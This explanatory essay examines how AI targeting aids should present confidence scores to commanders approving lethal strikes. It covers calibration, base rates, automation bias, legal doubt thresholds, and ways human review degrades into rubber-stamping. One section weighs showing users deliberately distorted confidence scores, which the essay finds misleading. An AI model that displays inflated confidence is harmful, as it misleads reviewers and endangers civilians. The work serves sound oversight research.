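# How AI decision aids should express confidence to human reviewers of lethal choices

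## The decision aid, the reviewer and the score

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to search video, satellite images and intercepted communications and to propose targets. Such software is a decision aid, which recommends, ranks or scores options while a person makes the formal decision. In targeting, that person is the reviewer, who must approve or reject each proposal before anyone fires. Many proposals come with a confidence score, a number or phrase that expresses how likely the recommendation is to be right. Governments count on the reviewer to catch the software's mistakes, and the score is one of the few clues the reviewer has to which recommendations are wrong. Deciding how to calculate and display the score draws on probability theory, law and experimental psychology.

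A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical strike proposal that reaches a commander at 2.47 in the morning. The target is one of seven on a list that a joint operations centre has been working on since the previous shift. A coalition partner supplied the AI model, and the partner's intelligence staff, none of whom the commander has met, spent sixteen hours building a "pattern of life", a record of the target's movements and habits. The stated confidence is 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, including thirty seconds for the legal officer.

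This can look very simple on a screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes the US military's main targeting software. A yellow box appears around an object that computer vision has picked out of live drone or satellite video. The user selects the object, compares available aircraft or weapons by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same interface. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, a hostile opinion piece, quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer saying "left click, right click, left click" while demonstrating how a detection enters the targeting workflow.

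The law of armed conflict requires the commander to judge that the target is military (distinction), that the expected civilian harm is not excessive against the military advantage (proportionality), and that the attackers have taken feasible steps to spare civilians (precaution). A score of 0.94 is relevant to part of the first judgment and to very little of the other two.

The commander did not build the model and cannot fully audit it. In ninety seconds, a reviewer probably won't learn useful details such as which version is running, what data it was trained on, how often it errs in this terrain and how many similar objects it passed over. The article on The Cove proposes that operators read out the model's identifier and a flag for the origin of its data along with the score, and that the commander acknowledge each item by name. The proposal suggests that reviewers cannot yet count on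 having this information.

### What the software proposes, and to whom

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts military decision aids into those that describe a situation, predict, or prescribe a course of action. Many systems do more than one. A more concrete description of the system's job helps a reviewer, because a score means something different for each job.

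Some aids detect objects. A computer-vision model labels a shape in an image as a tank or a launcher, and the reviewer can look at the same image and disagree. Other aids score people. Skynet, a programme of the US National Security Agency, reportedly used phone records from Pakistan's mobile network to give each person a score, high for suspected couriers of terrorist groups and low for civilians. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that Skynet was probably only one part of how the agency identified targets. Israel's Lavender reportedly rates people in Gaza from 1 to 100 in a similar way. The reviewer of such a score has much less to look at, because a photograph doesn't show whether someone belongs to an armed group.

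Other aids produce rankings. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives the example of an aid for an officer who directs artillery across a corps. The aid might list likely threats, rank them by priority and suggest which units could best engage them. A ranking depends on what somebody decided to value, so it isn't true or false in the way a label is. A reviewer who asks whether the top entry is "right" may be asking both whether the aid assessed the threats correctly and whether it applied the right priorities.

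The newest aids use large language models, which let analysts ask questions in ordinary language and get back written summaries, assessments of the enemy's intent and possible courses of action. This text may include no confidence score, in which case reviewers take its fluency as a sign of how reliable it is. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, warns that these models produce false but persuasive analysis, which commanders are more likely to accept because it sounds persuasive, especially under the pressure of war.

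Several people work on a target between its proposal and the strike. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) follows a US Army corps through exercises with Maven and lists the steps: find potential targets, identify them, locate them, filter out those that are not lawful and valid, prioritize the rest, assign them to firing units, and fire. Intelligence analysts pass their work to decision-makers, who pass theirs to the firing units. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of all targeting work. One system's output can also be another system's input, so a doubt about the first detection may be lost before a name or grid reference reaches the person who approves it.

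"Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026. This may well be literally true, but it leaves open how good those decisions are. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that putting a person in the loop creates a false sense of security. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) takes a similar view of automated decisions in civilian life. It holds that adding a human does not in itself improve outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability for the system.

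The pace of decisions is part of the problem. Probasco reports that Army leaders described a vision in which firing units make a thousand decisions an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. The corps in the exercises ran its targeting cell with roughly 20 people. If all 20 did nothing but review, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Three things called confidence

People in a targeting room can use "confidence" to mean the machine's score, the strength of the evidence or their own certainty, and switching between these meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

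The machine calculates its score, which for an image detector typically reflects how strongly the pixels match one class, such as "launcher", against the other classes the model learned. The scenario on The Cove doesn't specify what its 0.94 measures. It could apply to very different claims: that the object is a launcher, that a man belongs to an armed group, or that the man in the car is the man on the list. Only testing can show whether the score is calibrated, meaning that 94 of every 100 proposals with that score prove correct.

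The strength of the evidence depends on how much information supports a judgment and how good that information is. Intelligence agencies call this analytic confidence and distinguish it from the likelihood that the judgment is true. Suppose a detector gives two objects a score of 0.94. The first appears in a single frame from one drone, while radar and an intercepted call also place the second where the detector located it. One new photograph could overturn the first judgment but probably not the second.

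The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office suggested a "competency measure" that would start from the usual probability and account for the machine's training on the specific task (CDAO, 2022). This seems sensible because soldiers in the exercises that Probasco studied noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted, and a score won't necessarily fall when that happens.

A reviewer can become more certain without any new evidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports an experiment in which teams of people answered questions with help from two AI systems. When one of the AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take up correct advice 64.5% of the time. The teams took the agreement as confirmation that they were right. A commander who reads a score of 0.94, watches the video and then feels sure may similarly be counting the score twice, first as the machine's opinion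 and then as their own conviction.

### Leaning on the machine too much and too little

Overreliance means accepting a decision aid's advice when it is wrong. It is a behaviour, which makes it different from trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person can distrust a system and still go along with it. A person who approves everything from a highly accurate system will also have a good record without having judged anything. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, AI advice led teams to give up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, the rate rose above 10%. Two detectors trained on similar images could easily make the same mistake.

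Automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence, is one route to overreliance. In *Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA, Skitka describes a flight simulation in which eighty students tracked a moving circle with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that prompted them when something needed a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. Six times the aid gave a prompt that the other instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. The aid also missed six events, of which students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

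The students underestimated the aid, guessing that its prompts were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, but this did not protect them from its errors. Removing the aid would not have solved the problem either, since over all 100 events the students who had it responded correctly more often (about 89 times, against 84 for those without it). These were undergraduates using a joystick, and soldiers have more training and more at stake. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research up to then, found a related problem among experts as well as beginners. This was complacency, in which people under several demands at once stop monitoring the machine properly, and simple practice did not remove it.

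Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when it is right. A reviewer who saw the aid mistake a school bus for a launcher on Monday may reject its correct identification of a launcher on Tuesday. In the question-answering experiment, the teams missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct AI advice, more than double the rate at which the AIs misled them, though some of those misses may have reflected confidence in their own answers rather than distrust of the AI. Kahn gives an example of how overruling a machine can be dangerous. The US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

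### A real check and a rubber stamp

If a reviewer approves 99 proposals out of 100, the reviewer might not be paying attention, or the aid might be excellent. The quality of the review depends on how differently the reviewer treats wrong and right recommendations.

A rubber stamp is a review whose results barely differ from approving everything. If 90 of 100 proposals are right and 10 are wrong, a rubber stamp lets about 10 wrong targets through. A reviewer who rejects ten proposals at random to look diligent removes, on average, one wrong target and nine right ones. Fewer strikes go ahead, but one in ten of them is still a mistake. A real check rejects wrong proposals much more often than right ones. If the reviewer rejects eight of the ten wrong proposals but also nine of the 90 right ones, 83 strikes go ahead and two of them are mistakes, about one in forty.

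*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the same task in terms of signal detection, the theory of how observers tell a faint signal from noise. The reviewer looks for cues that something is wrong with the machine's output. A badly designed display, too little time or too little training can make these cues harder to detect. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out the irony that developers build these systems to outdo human judgment, then appoint the same fallible humans to oversee them. The paper adds that showing overseers confidence scores, an obvious remedy, has had inconsistent effects.

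### Why look to intelligence and medicine

Armed forces keep most of what they know about their own strikes secret, so some of the evidence has to come from other fields. Intelligence and medicine are useful because both have long had to tell decision-makers how sure an expert or a machine is. An analyst tells a minister that a coup is "likely", and software marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram for a radiologist. Researchers in both fields have also tested how people respond to this information, and many of the people they tested were professionals doing something close to their own work. Such participants are rare. Of the 22 experiments on reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

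Intelligence analysis and radiology are far from perfect comparisons, most obviously because they allow more time. An intelligence estimate can take days, and a radiologist with doubts can usually order another scan, but the commander at 2.47 has a minute and a half to decide, with two radios going.

Targeting also differs from medicine because an enemy, unlike a tumour, can learn how it is detected and deceive the system. Enemies put out decoys, hide launchers under civilian roofs and change their habits once a pattern becomes known, so an aid's past accuracy may be a poor guide to the next case. Intelligence analysts know this problem well, and on this point their experience is closer to targeting than doctors' is.

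Reviewers of strikes also seldom learn whether they were right. In medicine, a biopsy or a later scan often shows whether a diagnosis was correct. Targeting software can store battle damage assessments, but a picture of a collapsed building shows little about who was inside. When a reviewer rejects a target, there may be no follow-up to establish, for example, whether a van was carrying rockets.

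## What a confidence score can tell a reviewer

A score of 0.94 means a 94% chance that the target is valid only if the score is calibrated, which in symbols means

P(target is valid | score = s) = s

for every score s that the aid produces. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, note that no real system meets this definition exactly and that nobody could confirm it from a finite number of cases anyway. In practice an aid is more or less well calibrated.

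A reviewer also needs discrimination, meaning that valid targets get higher scores than invalid ones. An aid can have either property without the other. In the invented example below, four aids each score the same 100 vehicles, 50 of which are missile launchers.

| Aid | Scores of the 50 launchers | Scores of the 50 other vehicles | Calibrated? | Discriminates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all 0.50 | all 0.50 | yes | no |
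| B | all 0.99 | all 0.90 | no | perfectly |
| C | 45 at 0.90, 5 at 0.10 | 5 at 0.90, 45 at 0.10 | yes | well |
| D | all 0.94 | all 0.94 | no | no |

Aid A's scores are correct but useless to a reviewer, because they contain no information about which vehicles are launchers. Although Aid B gives 0.90 to vehicles that are never launchers, a reviewer who knew to approve only vehicles scored 0.99 would make no mistakes. Engineers could fix Aid B in an afternoon by relabelling its scores, but relabelling can't add the information that Aid A's scores lack.

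### From raw output to a probability

An image classifier calculates a raw number, called a logit, for each class it has learned. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose the logits for one vehicle are 5 for "launcher", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "bus". Softmax turns them into about 0.94 for launcher, with the remaining 0.06 split between truck and bus.

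The classifier's scores look like probabilities because they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but they are calculated without using how often the classifier has been right. In a test on 10,000 images, *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) found a network's scores too close to 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues had found the same tendency in a 110-layer network. It was more accurate than a small network of an older type, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Their explanation is that once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training penalty by becoming more confident. In one training run, errors on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

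Softmax also divides the full 100% among the classes on its list, even when the object belongs to none of them. If the list has no class for combine harvesters, a combine harvester may still get a high score for another class. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026), a paper on ships in radar images, therefore tests measures of how far an image is from anything in the training data. A reviewer could use such a measure as a separate warning that the object is unfamiliar.

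Knowing which classes received the rest of the probability can also help. A score of 0.70 for "launcher" means something different if the other 0.30 all belongs to "school bus" than if it is spread over several kinds of military truck. *Measuring Classification Decision Certainty and Doubt* (Berenbeim, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023), a paper mainly from the US Army Cyber Institute, proposes reporting the gap between the top class and each alternative. With 0.50 for "launcher" and 0.48 for "school bus", the gap is only 0.02.

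Engineers usually correct overconfidence after training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number before applying softmax. In the example above, dividing by 2 lowers the launcher's score from 0.94 to 0.74, and "launcher" remains the top class. Engineers choose the divisor that makes the scores best fit a set of labelled images they kept out of training. Guo and colleagues found this method surprisingly effective on most of their datasets.

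The correction also depends on what the engineers count as a correct answer. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) examines the detection of people in infrared drone images, where the average person covers 0.09% of the image. The usual test accepts a detection only if its box overlaps enough with the true one, and with such tiny boxes a small offset is enough to fail. Detections that are visibly on a person then count as errors. Training for calibration lowers their scores, so a low score from such a system may mean only that the box is slightly off.

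### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram shows how closely an aid's confidence scores match how often it is correct. An evaluator sorts test cases into bins by score and plots the share of correct cases in each bin against the bin's average score. The points fall on the diagonal if the aid is perfectly calibrated and below it if the aid is overconfident.

The expected calibration error is the average distance from the diagram's diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Suppose 60 test proposals have an average score of 0.95 and 48 of them (80%) prove valid, while another 40 have an average score of 0.65 and 26 (65%) prove valid. The gaps are 0.15 and zero, so the expected calibration error is 0.09. The maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, is 0.15. If only high-scoring proposals reach the reviewer, 0.15 is the more relevant figure.

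Both figures depend on how the evaluator draws the bins, and they are unreliable when the test set is small. Small test sets are a serious problem for armed forces, which can confirm few outcomes. Even if a score of 0.94 is perfectly calibrated, a sample of 100 targets with that score could easily contain anywhere from 89 to 98 valid ones by chance, so an evaluator with 100 confirmed cases couldn't tell a true 0.94 from a true 0.90.

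The Brier score does not require bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, counting a valid target as 1 and an invalid one as 0, so lower is better. For a confidence score of 0.94, the squared difference is 0.88 if the target turns out to be invalid and almost nothing if it is valid. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and evaluators can separate the two parts. In the table, Aid C gets 0.09, Aid A gets 0.25 and Aid B gets 0.41. Aid A is useless, yet it gets a better Brier score than Aid B, which separates the vehicles perfectly and needs only its scores relabelled. An evaluator who looked only at the total might therefore reject Aid B in favour of Aid A.

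### What "90% accurate" leaves out

A hypothetical aid that flags launchers has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90 of every 100 launchers, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90 of every 100 other vehicles unflagged. Its maker could fairly call it 90% accurate.

In a farming valley, 20 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, a base rate of 2%. The aid flags 18 of the launchers and 98 of the other 980 vehicles, so only about 16% of its 116 flags are right. Near a military depot, 300 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, a base rate of 30%. There the aid flags 270 of the launchers and 70 of the other 700 vehicles, so about 79% of its 340 flags are right.

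The aid is the same in both places. A reviewer who knows only that it is "90% accurate" doesn't know the chance that this target is valid, which could be 16%, 79% or something else.

A reviewer can get the same answers more quickly by using odds with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The odds of a valid target are 1 to 49 in the valley and 3 to 7 near the depot. A flag is nine times as likely for a launcher (90%) as for another vehicle (10%), so it multiplies the odds by nine. The results are 9 to 49 and 27 to 7, or 16% and 79%.

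A calibrated score already includes the base rate of the cases in the calibration test. If engineers calibrated the score near the depot, a vehicle in the valley that the screen showed at 0.94 would have only about a 0.43 probability of being a launcher, even if launchers and farm vehicles each looked the same in both places.

Scores that are calibrated for the place of use also predict how many targets on a list are wrong. Each target's chance of being wrong is 1 minus its score, and the expected number of wrong targets is the sum of these chances. The scenario on The Cove has a list of seven targets. If their scores were 0.97, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70, the sum would be 0.03 + 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.92. A commander who approved all seven should expect to hit about one wrong target, although no single score looks alarming. US Army leaders have described a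 pace of a thousand decisions an hour. If every decision approved a target with a score of 0.94, about 60 targets an hour would be wrong.

The sum is correct whether or not the errors are related, but related errors can cluster. If all the scores rely on the same outdated map, many lists may contain no errors and then one may contain several.

### How calibration fails in war

Temperature scaling and similar corrections assume that the aid will meet the same kinds of cases in use as in testing. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of research on object detectors, concludes that calibration often breaks when the cases differ, which is called distribution shift. Wrong detections may get high scores or correct ones low scores, and the miscalibration can vary with the object's type, size or region. It is hard to correct without labelled examples from the new setting. *Confidence Calibration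 of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) found that existing methods that try to do without such examples start from an overestimate of the system's accuracy there.

Fog, for example, can damage a detector's accuracy and calibration separately. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes from two earlier studies that recalibration can correct a detector's confidence scores while its accuracy still falls, and that conditions that differ from the training data hurt detectors mainly by making them miss objects. A reviewer would never notice these misses, because the aid submits only the objects it detects.

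In the most thorough test of the available remedies, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, from everyday photographs to mammograms, and tested them under realistic changes such as a new scanner, location or population. Models that started from large pretrained "foundation" models were consistently better calibrated, and averaging several models also helped. Methods designed for shift did not necessarily beat simpler ones. Improving calibration under shift often made it worse under the original conditions, so an aid that will do better in an unfamiliar theatre may look worse in a military buyer's acceptance test.

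None of those tasks had an opponent. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a 2025 review of research on recognising targets in radar images, lists jamming and adversarial interference among the conditions a system must withstand. An enemy can also make a calibrated score misleading, for example by building decoys. Suppose an aid gives 100 vehicles a score of 0.94, and 94 of them are launchers. If the enemy then builds 94 decoys that also score 0.94, only 94 of the 194 vehicles with that score are launchers, or 48%.

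Even when conditions don't change, wrong labels can make a confidence score misleading. Engineers measure calibration against labels that people have assigned. For a question such as membership of an armed group, those labels may be little more than earlier analysts' opinions. Suppose 94% of the men given a score of 0.94 are labelled as fighters, but one in ten of those labelled as fighters is a civilian. If the other labels are right, only about 85% of the men given that score are fighters. Testing the score against the same labels would not reveal the error. Labellers may also disagree, and a dataset that stores a single label for each case hides the disagreement. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that earlier research on calibration under shift looked at changes in the inputs and neglected changes in how people label them.

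A score can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for a subgroup. Suppose that 98% of proposals with a score of 0.94 are right in open desert, but only 78% are right in towns. If four-fifths of the test cases come from the desert, the overall figure is exactly 94%. A reviewer of a strike in a town, where the most civilians are, would then see a score of 0.94 for a proposal with a 78% chance of being right. The technical remedy is multicalibration, which requires the score to be calibrated within each of many subgroups as well as overall. This requires enough confirmed cases in every subgroup, and there may be very few from town strikes.

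Picking out the highest of many noisy scores also tends to select scores that are too high. If 1,000 vehicles each have a 50% chance of being a launcher, and an aid scores a random half of them 0.7 and the rest 0.3, the average score is correct at 0.5. But the top 500 vehicles all have a score of 0.7, and only about half of them are launchers. Scores that were calibrated at each level would not cause this error, so evaluators need to check the accuracy of the high scores as well as the average.

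Video makes the selection effect worse if the aid keeps the highest score from many frames. If an ordinary truck has a 1% chance of scoring 0.94 or higher in any one frame, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent frames. The real figure would be lower because successive frames resemble each other, but calibration on single images still does not hold for the highest of a hundred scores.

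An armed force could watch for these failures by comparing scores with whatever outcomes it can confirm after deployment.

### Adding other evidence to the score

A reviewer usually has other information and can use Bayes' rule to combine it with the score. For example, a calibrated score of 0.80 means the odds are 4 to 1 that a vehicle is a launcher. Radar then picks up a signal that accompanies 60% of launchers and 20% of other vehicles (all the numbers here are invented). The signal is three times as likely if the vehicle is a launcher, so the odds rise to 12 to 1, a 92% chance. If instead a drone films people loading the vehicle with hay, which happens with 5% of launchers and 40% of other vehicles, the odds are divided by eight and fall to 1 to 2, a 33% chance.

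This multiplication works only if the new evidence is independent of the score among launchers and also among other vehicles. Within each group, the signal must be as common at low scores as at high ones.

A second look at the picture the aid has already analysed usually fails this test. If the aid has mistaken a long load under a tarpaulin for a launcher, a person looking at the same frame will probably see a launcher too. The person's agreement is then almost as likely when the aid is wrong as when it is right, so the odds that the target is valid should stay close to 4 to 1, or about 80%. A reviewer who gives the agreement the same weight as the radar signal would put the chance at 92%, which is too high.

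*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) describes a person who has all the machine's inputs and some further information. Such a reviewer can improve on the score mainly by using the further information, though people sometimes also notice a detail in the shared inputs that the machine cannot use. Reviewers therefore need to know the aid's inputs. If an intercepted call helped to produce the score, an analyst who then cites the call as confirmation counts it twice. Similarly, a reviewer who lowers a locally calibrated score because launchers are rare in the valley repeats a correction that the calibration already made.

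The new evidence must also concern the same object. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, warns that a hostile object and a civilian one can come so close together that the system can't tell afterwards which is which. Suppose the two objects had probabilities of 0.94 and 0.02 of being hostile before they met. If a swap is as likely as not, each now has a probability of 0.48. An aid that leaves 0.94 attached to one of them could get the civilian killed. Later evidence can resolve the confusion. If one of the two is known to be hostile, evidence that one is civilian also shows that the other is hostile.

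Farrell also shows how combining evidence can go wrong when the list of possibilities is incomplete. One doctor thinks a patient's headaches are 99% likely to come from a migraine and 1% from a stroke. A second doctor thinks 99% allergies and 1% stroke. Standard methods of combining the two opinions give stroke a probability of 100%, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible. Farrell's preferred method assigns 99.99% to "something else". A Bayesian could reply that each doctor was wrong to give the other's main diagnosis a probability of exactly zero, and that even a small probability would avoid the absurd result. Either way, if two sensors flatly contradict each other, the reviewer should see the contradiction as well as the combined score.

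### Whether calibration is the right goal

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that even a perfectly calibrated confidence score can keep a sensible person from making the best decisions. By "sensible" they mean, roughly, that the person never becomes less willing to act because the machine's confidence or their own has risen.

Decoys can produce this result. In the invented example below, a reviewer notes whether they feel sure or doubtful before seeing the score.

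| Score | Reviewer sure | Reviewer doubtful | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 87 of 90 valid (97%) | 3 of 10 valid (30%) | 90 of 100 valid |
| 0.6 | 16 of 20 valid (80%) | 44 of 80 valid (55%) | 60 of 100 valid |

The score is perfectly calibrated, and the reviewer's feeling is informative too. But when the reviewer doubts a vehicle with a score of 0.9, it is usually a decoy, which resembles a textbook launcher in the features the aid uses but has left no tracks in the mud. Suppose the reviewer must send a second drone to every vehicle that is more likely than not to be a launcher. (A strike would require far more certainty.) The best policy for vehicles the reviewer doubts is to send the drone to those with a score of 0.6 and skip those with 0.9, which hardly anyone would think of doing.

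Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the score separately for each level of the person's own confidence. In the example, a doubtful reviewer would see 0.30 where the aid now shows 0.9, and 0.55 where it shows 0.6. These are still true probabilities, so this is a finer kind of calibration. It requires reviewers to record their own confidence first, and it requires enough confirmed cases at each level.

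The evidence that fitting an AI's confidence score to people's own confidence helps them is modest so far. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes a card game with 703 players. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, and could revise the guess after seeing a perfectly calibrated AI estimate. The experimenters biased the visible cards so that the players' confidence fitted the AI's better in some groups than in others. Players who started with the worse guess switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-fitting groups. But those groups had seen different cards. When the experimenters kept the cards the same and adjusted only the AI's score to fit the players' confidence, the gain was about 2 points.

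A follow-up, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), proves that people can more quickly learn when to follow an AI if its confidence is aligned with their own. The proof assumes that people always find out the true answer afterwards, whatever they decided, but reviewers of strikes seldom do.

A more radical proposal is to display deliberately wrong scores. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people questions, such as which period a painting came from, and showed them advice, after which they could revise their answers. The "AI" advice was an average of other people's answers. In the researchers' earlier data, people had adjusted their answers only about half the time. Exaggerating the advice's confidence made them adjust more often, and accuracy generally rose. Among British participants,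 exaggeration improved final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for recognising cities. In Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, Zou describes the uncalibrated AI as more beneficial for its user.

The advice on paintings was right 90% of the time, while people on their own were right 64% of the time, so almost anything that made them follow it would have helped. A reviewer of targets has a different job, which is to catch the cases where the aid is wrong. But the paper's model of the participants predicted that they would be most likely to move their answers when the advice was confident and incorrect. Vodrahalli and colleagues tested no experts. They accept that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use.

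*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) found that overly cautious AI confidence scores can improve people's own calibration. In the experiment, 300 novices estimated the chance that white blood cells were cancerous, first practising with an AI that was right 94% of the time and then working without it. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only "cancerous" or "not cancerous". Only the first group became better calibrated, with its calibration error falling by about a third. Its members learned to make less extreme estimates in general, but they didn't learn which cells they should be less sure about. That general caution could still be useful in training reviewers. The experiment did not test whether cautious scores help people make decisions while they are using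 the AI.

The main objection to any distorted score is that people will take it literally, and several people in a targeting room have good reason to. Suppose an aid displays 0.94 for targets whose calibrated score is 0.80. An officer who adds up the expected errors on a list of 50 such targets will predict three wrong targets when the true expectation is ten. A legal officer weighing the risk to civilians and a commander who has set a minimum probability for a strike will also rely on the wrong figure.

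An inflated score may do the most harm to reviewers who combine evidence correctly. With the calibrated 0.80, the film of people loading hay brought the chance of a launcher down to 33%. With an inflated 0.94, the same calculation gives 66%, so the reviewer would conclude that a vehicle that is probably a farm truck is probably a launcher. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* itself rejects secret distortion and recommends that designers keep the calibrated probability available to users and openly label any altered signal as a separate signal with its own purpose.

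## How sure a reviewer must be to approve a strike

A commander who knows that a target has a 94% chance of being valid must still decide whether that is enough to approve a strike. In decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, the answer depends on how bad a wrongful strike is compared with passing up a valid target.

Let p be the probability that the target is valid, L the loss from striking an invalid target and M the loss from letting a valid one go. Approving the strike has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, and rejecting it has an expected loss of pM. Approval is the better choice if (1 − p)L is less than pM, which is the same as

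p > L / (L + M).

If a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 19/20, or 95%, and the commander should reject the target at 94%. A ratio of 9 to 1 gives a threshold of 90%, and 99 to 1 gives 99%. Conversely, a commander who approves targets at 94% but no lower is acting as if a wrongful strike were about 16 times as bad as a missed one.

Here p is the probability given all the evidence, so the reviewer can use the score on the screen as p only if the score is calibrated and the reviewer has no evidence beyond what it reflects. The threshold is the minimum probability for approval, and most approved targets may be above it. With a 95% threshold, about 2.5% of strikes would be wrong, not 5%, if the approved targets were spread evenly between 95% and 100%.

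### Bystanders and the chance to look again

The right confidence threshold varies from strike to strike. Suppose that destroying a real launcher does 10 units of good, and that destroying a farm truck and killing its driver does 190 units of harm (the units are invented). On an empty road, the threshold is 190/200, or 95%. Now suppose the vehicle is next to a house, where a strike would do an expected 5 units of harm to bystanders whether or not the vehicle is a launcher. A wrongful strike then does 195 units of harm, and a correct one does only 5 units of net good, so the threshold rises to 195/200, or 97.5%. If the expected harm to bystanders reaches 10 units, the threshold is 100% and no confidence score could justify the strike.

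An estimate of civilian harm that counts only bystanders leaves out the people being targeted, who are civilians if the identification is wrong. If a strike would kill all three people in a car, and there is a 94% chance that they are fighters, the expected number of civilian deaths is 0.06 × 3 = 0.18 even with no bystanders nearby.

Reviewers can often wait as well as approve or reject. Suppose a drone could settle the question by watching the vehicle on the empty road for ten more minutes, but a real launcher would have a 20% chance of getting away in that time. At p = 0.97, striking now has an expected loss of 0.03 × 190 = 5.7. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.97 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.9, so the commander should wait, although the target is above the 95% threshold. If e is the chance that a valid target escapes during the wait, an immediate strike is the best choice only when

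p > L / (L + eM),

which in this case is 99%. If a valid target is certain to escape, e is 1 and the threshold falls back to 95%. A real second look usually leaves some doubt, so the threshold would lie somewhere between the two.

The reviewer needs to know how long the target will stay in place, which no confidence score includes. If a targeted man will be asleep in the same house until dawn, a ninety-second limit on the review reflects the staff's schedule rather than any risk that he will leave.

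### Verification and doubt in the law

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty, it took "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. As in the calculation about waiting, an attacker who can look again with little risk or delay must do so, however high the score already is.

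Early in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly labelled a military facility, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A second algorithm reading the same database would have repeated the mistake, but a recent photograph of the playground might have revealed it.

If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar rule for buildings that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither article gives a percentage. If "doubt" meant any doubt at all, almost no strike would be lawful, since even a score of 0.99 leaves some. The United Kingdom declared on ratification that the rule for persons applies only to "substantial doubt" that remains after the commander has assessed the available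 information.

The doubt rule also limits what decision theory can justify. If the loss from missing a launcher that is about to fire on a city is three times the loss from a wrongful strike, the formula gives a threshold of 25%. Above that threshold, the commander should strike even if the vehicle is probably a farm truck. Article 50 contains no exception for high stakes. According to the British declaration, however, the rule doesn't override a commander's duty to protect the troops, so the commander may still weigh some of the losses.

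Courts judge a commander by what a reasonable person would have done with the same information. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes the test as what a trained and competent commander would decide under similar conditions. A mistaken strike isn't automatically unlawful, and a reckless strike isn't excused because it happened to hit the right target. What the commander knew about the aid also carries some legal weight. A reasonable commander who had read that 0.94 scores are right only 78% of the time in towns would not treat a 0.94 score in a town as a 94% chance of being right.

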